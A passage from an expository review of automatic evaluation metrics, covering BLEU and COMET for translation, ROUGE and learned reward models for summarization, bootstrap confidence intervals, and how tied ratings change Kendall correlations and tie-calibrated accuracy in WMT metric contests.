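Among the 1,717 system pairs in which people significantly preferred one system, BLEU scored the other system higher 203 times and COMET did so about 60 times. The median BLEU difference in those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, which many researchers would have accepted as an improvement.

The last column leaves out both the pairs that people could not separate and those with the clearest differences. The scorers rank in the same order as they do on all pairs, apart from a few close places among the overlap scores, and Kocmi and colleagues take this as a sign that outliers do not distort accuracy. A terrible system can add only one correct answer per comparison, however terrible it is. But the percentages still depend on how hard the pairs are. BLEU gets 74.3% on the 541 harder pairs and 94.6% on the 1,176 with the clearest differences, so accuracy figures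 from different sets of systems can't be compared.

Testing the scorer's own differences for significance also improved accuracy. When Kocmi and colleagues counted only pairs with a significant difference in BLEU, its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.4%, while COMET's rose from 83.4% to 95.1% under the same rule. However, the developer gets no verdict on the other pairs, and people saw a significant difference in 27.4% of those that BLEU left undecided.

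BLEU also influenced which models appear in the data. Microsoft's developers used it to decide which new models were worth a human evaluation, so models that BLEU wrongly scored as worse rarely reached the raters. In 161 comparisons between successive Microsoft models, BLEU was right 99.4% of the time, more often than any other scorer. In 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, where Microsoft had not used BLEU to choose the models, BLEU was right 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. Kocmi and colleagues read this as a sign that BLEU had led them to discard improvements. They admit that the evidence is indirect, because nobody rated the discarded models, and that pairs which pass a BLEU filter may be easy for any scorer.

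### Why papers still report BLEU beside a learned scorer

A learned scorer's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same data. COMET's 83.4% can be compared with BLEU's 74.6% because both come from the same pairs and the same ratings. The difference of 8.8 points is what a developer gained by replacing a count of matching words, which needs no training, with a model trained on human ratings. COMET also led, by 97.3% to 89.9%, in news translation into languages for which WMT had no human ratings, which suggests that its lead did not depend on an unfair advantage from training.

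Human ratings account for only part of COMET's gain over BLEU. COMET also builds on a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, as do Prism and BERTScore, which beat BLEU by 6.0 and 3.7 points without using human ratings. ESIM, which does use ratings, falls between the two. Comparing COMET with BLEU alone therefore measures the combined benefit of pretraining and human ratings, and separating them requires a baseline such as Prism.

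Kocmi and colleagues recommended COMET as the main score and chrF as the second, and wanted researchers to stop using BLEU. Researchers now use BLEU mainly as a secondary score to link new results to old ones, as in *Nsanku* (2026), a test of language models on Ghanaian languages. However, in the 2026 WMT results that *Hy-MT3* (2026) reprints, spBLEU agreed with human ratings of whole systems slightly better than a 2022 version of COMET did, though less well than the best LLM judges.

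## Learned rewards for summaries, tested against ROUGE

ROUGE is the standard overlap score for summaries, as BLEU is for translation. Developers used it to rank systems and also trained summarizers to maximize it. A learned replacement therefore had to agree with human ratings better than ROUGE did, both before and after a summarizer was trained to maximize the new score. A correlation on a fixed set of summaries cannot show whether the agreement lasts after that training.

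### What ROUGE counts

The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced four variants, all of which count what a generated summary shares with one or more human-written references. ROUGE-N counts n-grams and divides by the number in the reference:

$$\text{recall}_N = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{out}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)}$$

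BLEU divides by the number in the output instead. Many researchers now report an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two shares.

Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the summary is "On Monday the committee approved the budget". The summary contains seven of the reference's eight words and no others, so its ROUGE-1 F-score is 0.93. The two texts share four two-word sequences, out of seven in the reference and six in the summary, so the ROUGE-2 F-score is 0.62. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "the committee approved the budget", which has five words and gives an F-score of 0.67. ROUGE-W gives more weight to unbroken runs, and ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order, however far apart.

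Word overlap has an extra weakness for summaries because the writer chooses what to include. A summary that reported how each member voted might be just as useful but share few words with this reference. More references help, and *SummEval* (2020) used eleven for each article. But CNN/DailyMail, the news article collection used in most summarization research, has only one per article.

### ROUGE as a training reward

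In supervised training, a summarizer learns to reproduce the references. In reinforcement learning, it writes summaries and learns to favor those that get a higher score, called a reward. ROUGE was the usual reward. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) gave early evidence that training on ROUGE alone can hurt readability. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles, and the model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. Combining the ROUGE reward with supervised training fixed this problem.

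Part of the trouble is that ROUGE's good reputation came from system-level correlations, whereas a reward has to score one summary at a time.

### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how poorly ROUGE agreed with human ratings and then trained a replacement. Their data came from an earlier project and covered 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with four machine summaries and the human reference. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary −1, 0 or 1 for overall quality, and the average was the human score.

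The replacement reads the article and the summary but no reference. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns both texts into vectors, and a small network trained on the ratings turns the vectors into a score. Böhm and colleagues tried two training objectives. One was to minimize the squared error against the human score. The other used only people's preferences. If the model gives two summaries of an article the scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

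$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

and training raises this probability for the pairs in which people did prefer it. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 10 to every score for one article would change nothing, so the objective does not make scores for different articles comparable, and an absolute error would be meaningless for such a model. Correlation within an article and pairwise accuracy still make sense.

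Böhm and colleagues also tested whether each scorer could identify good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average human rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Precision is the share of the scorer's picks that are good by this definition, and recall is the share of all good summaries that the scorer picks.

| Scorer | Spearman | Pearson | Precision | Recall |
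|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.311 | 0.307 | 0.409 | 0.446 |
| Embedding similarity, InferSent | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.460 |
| Embedding similarity, BERT | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Learned reward, without BERT | 0.318 | 0.335 | 0.481 | 0.524 |
| Learned reward, with BERT | 0.505 | 0.531 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

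The embedding scores compare vectors for the summary and the reference, so a paraphrase can score well, but they barely improve on word counts. The learned rewards in the table use the preference objective. Training the BERT reward with squared error instead gave a slightly lower Spearman correlation, 0.487. All the figures for learned rewards come from five-fold cross-validation, so no model is tested on summaries it was trained on.

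Precision should be compared with chance. Ties aside, at most two of an article's five summaries can be good, so picking summaries at random could give a precision of up to 0.4. ROUGE-1's precision of 0.392 may be little better than chance.

Precision and recall are reported as well as correlation because a reward and an evaluation metric have different purposes. A metric should rank summaries at every level of quality, whereas a reward mainly has to separate the best from the rest, because training moves the summarizer towards whatever scores highest. Suppose people rank five summaries 1 to 5, with 5 the best. One scorer ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 and another ranks them 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. Both have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the human ranking, but the first scorer gives its top rank to the best summary, while the second gives it to the summary people ranked 3. The table has a similar case,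 in which the learned reward without BERT and the BERT similarity score have almost identical correlations, but the learned reward's precision is four points higher.

Böhm and colleagues then trained summarizers with the new reward. In their cleanest comparison, they changed little in an existing system except its reward. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average rose from 1.75 with ROUGE-L as the reward to 2.20 with the learned reward. They gave the higher rating to the learned-reward summary for 75% of the articles and to the ROUGE-L summary for 15%. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, so a developer who checked only ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

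A second experiment compared three systems that copy sentences from the article, with five raters and 30 articles. The human ratings averaged 2.52 for a system trained on the learned reward, 2.27 for Refresh and 1.66 for ExtAbsRL. Their ROUGE-1 scores were in the opposite order, at 39.6, 40.0 and 41.5. The systems differed in design as well as in reward, so the human ratings do not isolate the effect of the reward. The comparison does show that ROUGE favoured longer and more repetitive summaries. ExtAbsRL's summaries were about nine words longer than those of the system trained on the learned reward, and four of its 30 contained redundant sentences.

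These are small samples, and each summarizer was trained to one level of optimization. They leave open what happens when a developer pushes harder.

### Agreement as the summarizer improves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied that question at OpenAI with far more data. Their summarizer, called the policy, condensed Reddit posts into a sentence or two. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same post, making 64,832 comparisons in all. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, using the same preference formula as above, and then trained the policy to maximize the reward. They sent summaries from the new policies to the labellers and repeated the process.

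An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that labellers liked but researchers did not. This time the researchers trained the labellers and checked their choices throughout. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

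Stiennon and colleagues tested the scorers on pairs of summaries that the same policy had written for the same post, so a scorer could not do well just by telling a good system from a bad one. The table shows how often each scorer chose the same summary as a labeller, with standard errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Summaries from | Another labeller | Larger reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer one |
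|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised policy | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 54.4 ± 1.3 |
| Large supervised policy | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| Large policy trained on the reward | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |
| Large supervised policy, news articles | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 55.2 ± 1.4 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |

The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as a second labeller did. That is a high standard, but it is not the human ceiling. Suppose each labeller independently picks the more popular summary of a pair with probability $p$. Two labellers then agree with probability $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a scorer that always picked the more popular summary would agree with a labeller with probability $p$, which is higher. Solving for $p$ gives

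$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For the first row, $a = 0.686$ gives $p = 0.80$ if all pairs are equally hard. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the others, the ceiling is no higher than $a$. The true ceiling for the first row is therefore between 69% and 80%. The majority vote of at least three labellers agreed with another labeller 74% of the time, which is within this range.

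After the policy had trained on the reward, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about seven points above chance to chance. The reward model's agreement fell by about as many points, from 69.7% to 62.3%, but remained above chance. Labellers also agreed with one another less about the improved summaries, which suggests that the pairs had become harder to tell apart. The reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another, although the figure for agreement between labellers, 60.4%, has a wide margin of error.

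The reward model had another advantage, since its training data included more than 8,000 pairs of summaries written by earlier policies that had trained on a reward. Those summaries were much like the ones in this test. Developers can keep a learned scorer up to date this way if they collect new labels, but they can't do the same with ROUGE, which isn't trained.

The last row of the table shows how the reward model did on CNN/DailyMail, which it wasn't trained on. It still matched the labellers, but choosing the longer summary did almost as well. A preference for length was also its clearest fault in other tests. When people edited summaries to improve them, the larger reward model and human judges both preferred the edited version 89% of the time if it was longer than the original. If it was shorter, the reward model preferred it 66% of the time and human judges 76%.

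This data set also has a problem with its references. Labellers gave the references an average score of 5.54 out of 7 as summaries, and gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article. Most of the gap is due to the greater length of those three sentences. But Stiennon and colleagues also examined 20 cases in which the reference lost badly, and found that 13 references left out a key point of the article and 10 added facts that were not in it. The references were originally highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A high ROUGE score on this data therefore means that a summary is similar to a text people do not especially like.

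### What happens when a policy maximizes the score

There is a simple case in which a correlation on ordinary outputs would predict the result of optimization. A program draws $N$ summaries of a post and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-$N$. If scores and quality follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the expected gain in quality over a random draw is

$$\text{gain} = r \,\sigma_q\, E_N$$

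where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality among the draws and $E_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values, about 2.5 when $N$ is 100. A scorer with a correlation of 0.3 would gain 0.75 standard deviations and one with 0.5 would gain 1.25. More draws would always help, for any scorer with a positive correlation.

Stiennon and colleagues ran this procedure with up to 2,048 draws, using ROUGE and three reward models as the scorer. The scorers' different units did not matter because best-of-$N$ depends only on the order of the scores. Labellers then compared the chosen summaries with the references. With ROUGE, quality peaked early, at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then fell with further draws. Quality could not fall this way under the formula, so the correlation among ordinary summaries cannot have held among the highest-scoring ones.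 Picking the top of a large sample favours summaries that the scorer overrates, and those may be rare enough to barely affect a correlation.

Reward models fail in the same way under more pressure. The training objective for the policy includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model it started from:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

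Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, and the fraction compares the new and original policies' probabilities of writing that summary. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the original to increase its reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at several values of $\beta$ against an early reward model. As the policy moved away from the original, labellers at first liked the summaries more. Then their preference fell while the reward model's prediction kept rising, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. The over-optimized summaries were long and full of odd phrasing, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

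The learned reward was better than ROUGE on both counts, but it stayed reliable under optimization only up to a point. Correlations measured in advance did not reveal that point, and the researchers found it by asking people to judge summaries at each stage. With a moderate penalty, people preferred the smaller reward-trained policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. ROUGE again gave the opposite ranking, with the reward-trained policies slightly below the supervised ones.

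### How uncertain the correlations are

Many claims about summary scorers depend on small differences in correlation, though neither of these experiments did. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) asked how precise such correlations are. The usual confidence interval for a correlation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Summary scores generally do not, so the researchers used the bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on random resamples of the data to estimate how much it would vary.

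The data form a grid of systems and articles, so either or both can be resampled. Deutsch and colleagues resampled both. They drew the original number of systems with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They drew articles in the same way, built a new grid from the draws and calculated its correlation. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling the articles alone measures only how the correlation would vary for these particular systems on other articles.

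To check the method, they split the systems and articles in half at random, computed an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. For SummEval's system-level correlations, it did 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and articles, 81% when they resampled only systems and 70% when they resampled only articles. Their target was 95%, so they recommend resampling both. That target may be too high, and the recommended intervals therefore somewhat too wide. A correct 95% interval for a true value contains the estimate from a second sample of the same size only about 83% of the time, because the second estimate has its own error.

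The confidence intervals for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation with human ratings are wide. The interval was 0.49 to 0.74 for 58 systems from a 2008 summarization contest, and −0.09 to 0.84 for the 16 systems in SummEval. ROUGE-2 could therefore be putting anywhere from about 9% to 54% of the pairs of SummEval systems in the wrong order, though values near the middle are more likely than the extremes.

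One scorer can be better than another even when their intervals overlap, because both correlations come from the same summaries and human ratings and tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test accounts for this by putting the two scorers' numbers on a common scale, swapping them at random for about half the summaries and recalculating the difference in correlation. If random swaps often produce a difference as large as the real one, the real one may be due to chance. By this test, BERTScore and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions about the reference, beat ROUGE in some settings. None of the other scorers consistently beat all versions of ROUGE.

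### Systems with close scores

A year later Deutsch and colleagues found a way to narrow the intervals without more human ratings. Researchers usually calculate a scorer's system averages on the 100 or so articles that people have rated, but the scorer could grade summaries of all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. Using them all made the intervals 51% narrower on average for SummEval and 16% narrower for REALSumm, a similar collection with 25 systems. The human averages still come from 100 articles and are now the main source of noise.

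The same work found the near-zero correlation for ROUGE among systems with similar scores. Papers that reported an improvement on CNN/DailyMail typically claimed about half a ROUGE-1 point. Among pairs of systems no further apart than that, ROUGE's Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. Over all pairs, it was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. Most of ROUGE's overall correlation came from pairs several points apart. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

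The figure of 0.08 rests on about 24 pairs. If a scorer ordered 24 independent pairs by tossing a coin, its Kendall correlation would fall between −0.4 and 0.4 about 95% of the time, and the actual pairs are not even independent, because some share a system. ROUGE may therefore be somewhat better than chance on close systems or no better. Deutsch and colleagues say this too, and suggest that future projects spend their human ratings on direct comparisons between similar systems.

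### Choosing among twelve correlations

Since the data are so limited, a measure that uses them efficiently is valuable. Gao and colleagues checked how consistently each of their twelve measures ranked scorers. They also ran the permutation test with each measure on all 496 pairs of their 32 scorers and averaged the p-values. A low average means the measure often shows a clear difference between two scorers.

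| Grouping | Consistency: Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Average p-value: Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.125 |
| Within each input | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Within each system | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| System averages | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.381 |

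The rank measures on system averages, including the Kendall correlation used for the wide intervals above, do worst by a wide margin. They ignore the size of the gaps between systems, which loses much of the information when there are only 5 to 16 systems.

A developer choosing a reward needs the within-input figures, where Pearson is almost as consistent as it is for pooled outputs. But a measure can rank scorers the same way on both halves of a data set and still favour scorers that are wrong for a given use.

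### Other subjects and other raters

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short summaries of news, with Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts as the main exception. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reviewed the data sets used to test summary scorers and found that most draw on news articles, with dialogues the next most common source. Results on news may not carry over to other kinds of text. The review cites work by Ramprasad and colleagues in which two kinds of scorer for factual accuracy had Spearman correlations with human judgments of 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts.

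Dai and colleagues also report that the problem OpenAI found with ROUGE recurred on a larger scale. In 2022 Goyal and colleagues found that automatic metrics scored GPT-3's summaries far below those of older models trained on reference summaries, although people preferred GPT-3's. Much of the research since then has focused on whether summaries are faithful to their sources, because language models write fluently but still get facts wrong. Tests of faithfulness scorers often use classification instead of correlation, so the scorer must label each summary as faithful or unfaithful. Definitions of faithfulness vary, and some data sets also count a summary as unfaithful if it leaves facts out.

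The choice of raters also matters, as Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed. Böhm and colleagues trained and tested their reward on crowdworkers' ratings, with which it had a correlation of about 0.5. Its correlation with experts' ratings might be much lower. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by training their labellers to judge summaries as the researchers did, so their reward model learned the researchers' idea of a good summary.

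## Tied ratings in the 2022 translation metrics task

Kendall's correlation and pairwise accuracy depend on which of two outputs people rate higher, but people often rate both the same. Formulas treat these ties differently, and the choice of formula can move a scorer from first place to near the bottom. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Ties Matter*, in which Deutsch and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 WMT contest for translation scorers.

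### Where the ties come from

*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) describes human ratings for which professional translators marked errors in translations from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. Errors had the usual MQM weights (1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one), except that a minor punctuation error counted 0.1 points and a translation too garbled to analyse counted 25. A translation without errors scored 0.

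Many translations had no errors. The best English-to-German program averaged 0.79 points per translation, less than the penalty for one minor error. Scores are also sums of a few fixed amounts, so two translations with different faults can easily get the same total. The table counts pairs of translations of the same input.

| Languages | Pairs | Tied in the human scores | Both translations free of errors |
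|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 120,000 | 53% | 40% |
| Chinese–English | 197,000 | 42% | 32% |
| English–Russian | 138,000 | 44% | 29% |

Pooling translations of different inputs lowers the share of ties to 34%, 26% and 22%. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that ties hardly matter at the system level, because averages over many translations are rarely equal.

Tie rates varied far more between metrics than between language pairs. Metric-X, a large language model fine-tuned on human ratings, returns a decimal number and tied only 0.7% of the pairs of English–German translations. COMET-22 tied 1.3%. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights as the human raters' scoring method does, tied 71.9%. GEMBA-GPT-4, which Deutsch and colleagues added after the contest, prompts GPT-4 for a quality score and tied 69.6% because GPT-4 keeps returning the same few numbers.

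### Five kinds of pair and six formulas

As before, $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, meaning those that the scorer orders as people do and those that it reverses. Pairs with a tie on either side belong to neither group, and three more counts cover them:

- $T_h$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the human ratings.
- $T_m$ is the number that tie only in the scorer's numbers.
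- $T_{hm}$ is the number that tie in both.

The versions of Kendall's correlation combine these counts differently. WMT has used four of them as its official measure for single translations.

| Version | Formula | Official at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$ | never |
| $\tau_b$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$ | 2021–2022 |
| $\tau_c$ | $\dfrac{2(C-D)}{n^2(k-1)/k}$ | never |
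| $\tau_{10}$ | $\dfrac{C-D-T_m}{C+D+T_m}$ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| $\tau_{13}$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D}$ | 2013 |
| $\tau_{14}$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D+T_m}$ | 2014–2016 |

In $\tau_c$, $n$ is the number of outputs and $k$ is the number of distinct values in whichever column has fewer.

Kendall's original $\tau_a$ divides by all pairs, so ties lower its maximum. If 53% of pairs tie in the human ratings, an exact copy of those ratings scores only 0.47. The denominators of $\tau_b$ and $\tau_c$ adjust for ties, and an exact copy has a $\tau_b$ of 1.

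The three versions that WMT's organizers devised leave out every pair that people tied. In the early contests, the organizers did not want to penalize a scorer for a small difference where people saw none. Later, when crowdworkers supplied the ratings, the organizers kept only pairs with a large difference in rating, because small differences were unreliable. The versions differ in how they treat a pair that only the scorer ties: $\tau_{10}$ counts it as an error, $\tau_{13}$ leaves it out, and $\tau_{14}$ counts it only in the denominator.

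### Fifteen pairs, one at a time

Deutsch and colleagues show the problem with six outputs, which people rate 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Scorer 1 gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and scorer 2 gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With the outputs labelled A to F, the fifteen pairs fall into four sets.

| Pairs | Number | People | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of A, B, C and D | 6 | tie | tie | no tie |
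| One of A–D with E | 4 | E higher | E higher | E higher |
| One of A–D with F | 4 | F higher | F higher | F higher |
| E with F | 1 | F higher | E higher | F higher |

Scorer 1 therefore has $C=8$, $D=1$ and $T_{hm}=6$, so it disagrees with the human ratings on one pair. Scorer 2 has $C=9$, $D=0$ and $T_h=6$, so it never reverses the human order, but it gives different scores to the two items in each of the six pairs that people rated equal.

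| Measure | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| $\tau_b$ | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/√135 = 0.77 |
| $\tau_c$ | 14/24 = 0.58 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| $\tau_{10}$, $\tau_{13}$ and $\tau_{14}$ | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Accuracy with ties | 14/15 = 0.93 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

(Deutsch and colleagues print half these values for $\tau_c$, because the formula in their table lacks the factor of 2.)

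All the Kendall versions have $C-D$ in the numerator, so the six ties that scorer 1 predicts correctly add nothing to it, while its one reversal makes its numerator two lower than scorer 2's. The WMT versions also ignore the six pairs that scorer 2 gets wrong, so they give it a perfect 1.00, the same as an exact copy of the human ratings. Only $\tau_b$ puts scorer 1 ahead, by less than 0.01.

**Accuracy with ties**, which Deutsch and colleagues propose instead, is the share of all pairs for which the scorer gives the same verdict as people, whether that verdict is a tie or an order:

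$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

They also define a matching correlation, $\tau_{eq} = 2\,\text{acc}_{eq}-1$, using the same relationship as between Kendall's correlation and pairwise accuracy when there are no ties. They recommend reporting the accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

Scorers with the same accuracy can behave very differently, so Deutsch and colleagues also calculated precision and recall separately for ties and for pairs with a winner. For ties, precision is $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_m)$, the share of the scorer's ties that are also human ties, and recall is $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_h)$, the share of human ties that the scorer also ties. When small differences between its scores were counted as ties, COMET-22 was better at recognising ties than at ordering the remaining pairs in the English–German data.

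### Averages that lose the hard inputs

The official $\tau_b$ is also undefined when a scorer gives every translation of an input the same number, because $C$, $D$ and $T_h$ are then all 0 and $\tau_b$ is 0 divided by 0. The same happens when people rate all the translations equally. WMT's software left such inputs out of the average, so different scorers' averages could cover different sets of inputs.

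A scorer can raise its average $\tau_b$ by giving the same score to every translation of an input it ranks badly, because that input is then left out of the average. Suppose its $\tau_b$ is 0.5 on each of 600 inputs and −0.1 on each of 400 harder ones, for an average of 0.26. If it returned a constant for each hard input, its average would rise to 0.5, although it would have become less informative. Deutsch and colleagues tried a version of this on Metric-X by dividing its range into buckets of equal width and replacing each score with its bucket number. With few buckets, many inputs dropped out and $\tau_b$ on the rest rose substantially.

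The effect also occurred without that trick. Raters scored 1,315 English–German inputs. Metric-X had a defined $\tau_b$ on 1,133 of them, and the translations of each of the other 182 probably all had the same human score. MaTESe had a defined $\tau_b$ on only 773. MaTESe's average of 0.281 was higher than Metric-X's 0.270, but Metric-X averaged 0.296 on those 773 inputs.

Counting an undefined value as 0 would close this loophole, but it would also penalize a scorer for ties that also appear in the human ratings. Pearson and Spearman correlations have the same problem because they are undefined when either set of scores is constant. Accuracy with ties is always defined, so it includes every input.

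### Choosing a threshold for ties

Accuracy with ties unfairly penalizes scorers that return decimals. If such a scorer gives two translations 0.8312 and 0.8309, the formula doesn't count them as tied, even though the difference is negligible in practice. Humans rated 53.4% of the English–German pairs as ties, so a scorer that returned the same number for everything would have an accuracy of 53.4%, while Metric-X gets 32.5%.

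Deutsch and colleagues solve this with tie calibration, which finds a threshold $\epsilon$ for each scorer. Two scores count as tied if they differ by no more than $\epsilon$. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of translations of the same input, calculate the absolute difference between the scorer's two numbers.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest, and calculate the accuracy with $\epsilon = 0$.
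3. Raise $\epsilon$ to the next difference in the list, turn the pairs at that difference into ties, and recalculate the accuracy.
4. Continue to the end of the list and keep the $\epsilon$ with the highest accuracy.

A new tie raises the accuracy if human raters also tied the pair, lowers it if the scorer had ordered the pair correctly, and leaves it unchanged if the scorer had ordered the pair wrongly. Scorer 2 from the example shows this.

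| Threshold | Human ties gained | Correct orders lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

Scorer 2 does best with a threshold of 1 or 2, which raises its accuracy to 0.67. Scorer 1 does best with a threshold of 0, which leaves its accuracy at 0.93.

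Pooling all translations in a real data set can produce hundreds of millions of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues found that a random 10% of the pairs was enough, because the resulting accuracy was always within 0.00005 of the exact value. However, the thresholds do not produce a ranking. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

The table shows results for four scorers and a constant scorer on the English–German data, with their ranks among 18 scorers in brackets. All the figures are based on comparisons between translations of the same input.

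| Scorer | $\tau_{10}$ | $\tau_{14}$ | $\tau_b$ | Accuracy with ties | The same, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.381 (1) | 0.384 (1) | 0.270 (4) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.366 (2) | 0.370 (2) | 0.258 (5) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | −0.459 (16) | 0.171 (13) | 0.281 (2) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | −0.367 (15) | 0.237 (10) | 0.322 (1) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
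| Constant | −1 (18) | 0 (17) | 0 (17) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first on the official measure of 2022 but fifteenth on $\tau_{10}$, the official measure of 2020, because $\tau_{10}$ counts its ties as errors. A scorer can improve its $\tau_{10}$ by breaking its ties at random, since random guesses would be right half the time. This would raise MaTESe's $\tau_{10}$ from −0.459 to about 0.15.

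Ties had less influence on the final ranking. The organizers ranked the metrics on 201 combinations of language, subject, grouping and measure, then took a weighted average of the ranks. Kendall correlations for single translations made up only 3/16 of the total weight. Metric-X came first, COMET-22 second and MaTESe sixth of 20.

With a large enough threshold, any scorer ties every pair, so its calibrated accuracy cannot fall below the share of human ties. REUSE, another 2022 entry, ordered translations of the same input worse than chance and still got 0.534. The useful part of the English–German scale therefore runs from 0.534 to the winner's 0.605. The range can be even narrower, as in the 2024 English–Spanish data, where Dilanni and Deutsch report 26 scorers between 0.680 and 0.689.

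### Noise that improves a score

WMT adopted calibrated accuracy as one of its official measures in 2023. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2023 methods with sentinel metrics, which are scorers built with a known defect. If a sentinel metric ranks high, the method that ranked it has a fault.

Perrella and colleagues tested tie calibration with two sentinels, which they made by adding a tiny amount of random noise to every score from MaTESe and from GEMBA-MQM, a scorer that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors. The noise is too small to change the order of two different scores, so its only effect is to break ties at random. A fair test should therefore not rank the noisy versions above the originals.

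The researchers then varied the share of human ties in the Chinese–English data by removing tied or untied pairs. In the full set, 24% of pairs were tied. When ties were rare, the noisy versions did significantly better than the originals. With no human ties left, noisy GEMBA-MQM would rank second among the scorers they compared, and the original would rank second to last.

The arithmetic is simple. Take the pairs that a scorer ties, and let $q$ be the share of them that people also tie. Keeping the ties is right for a share $q$ of these pairs. Breaking them at random is right for half of the rest, or $(1-q)/2$. Breaking them is therefore better whenever

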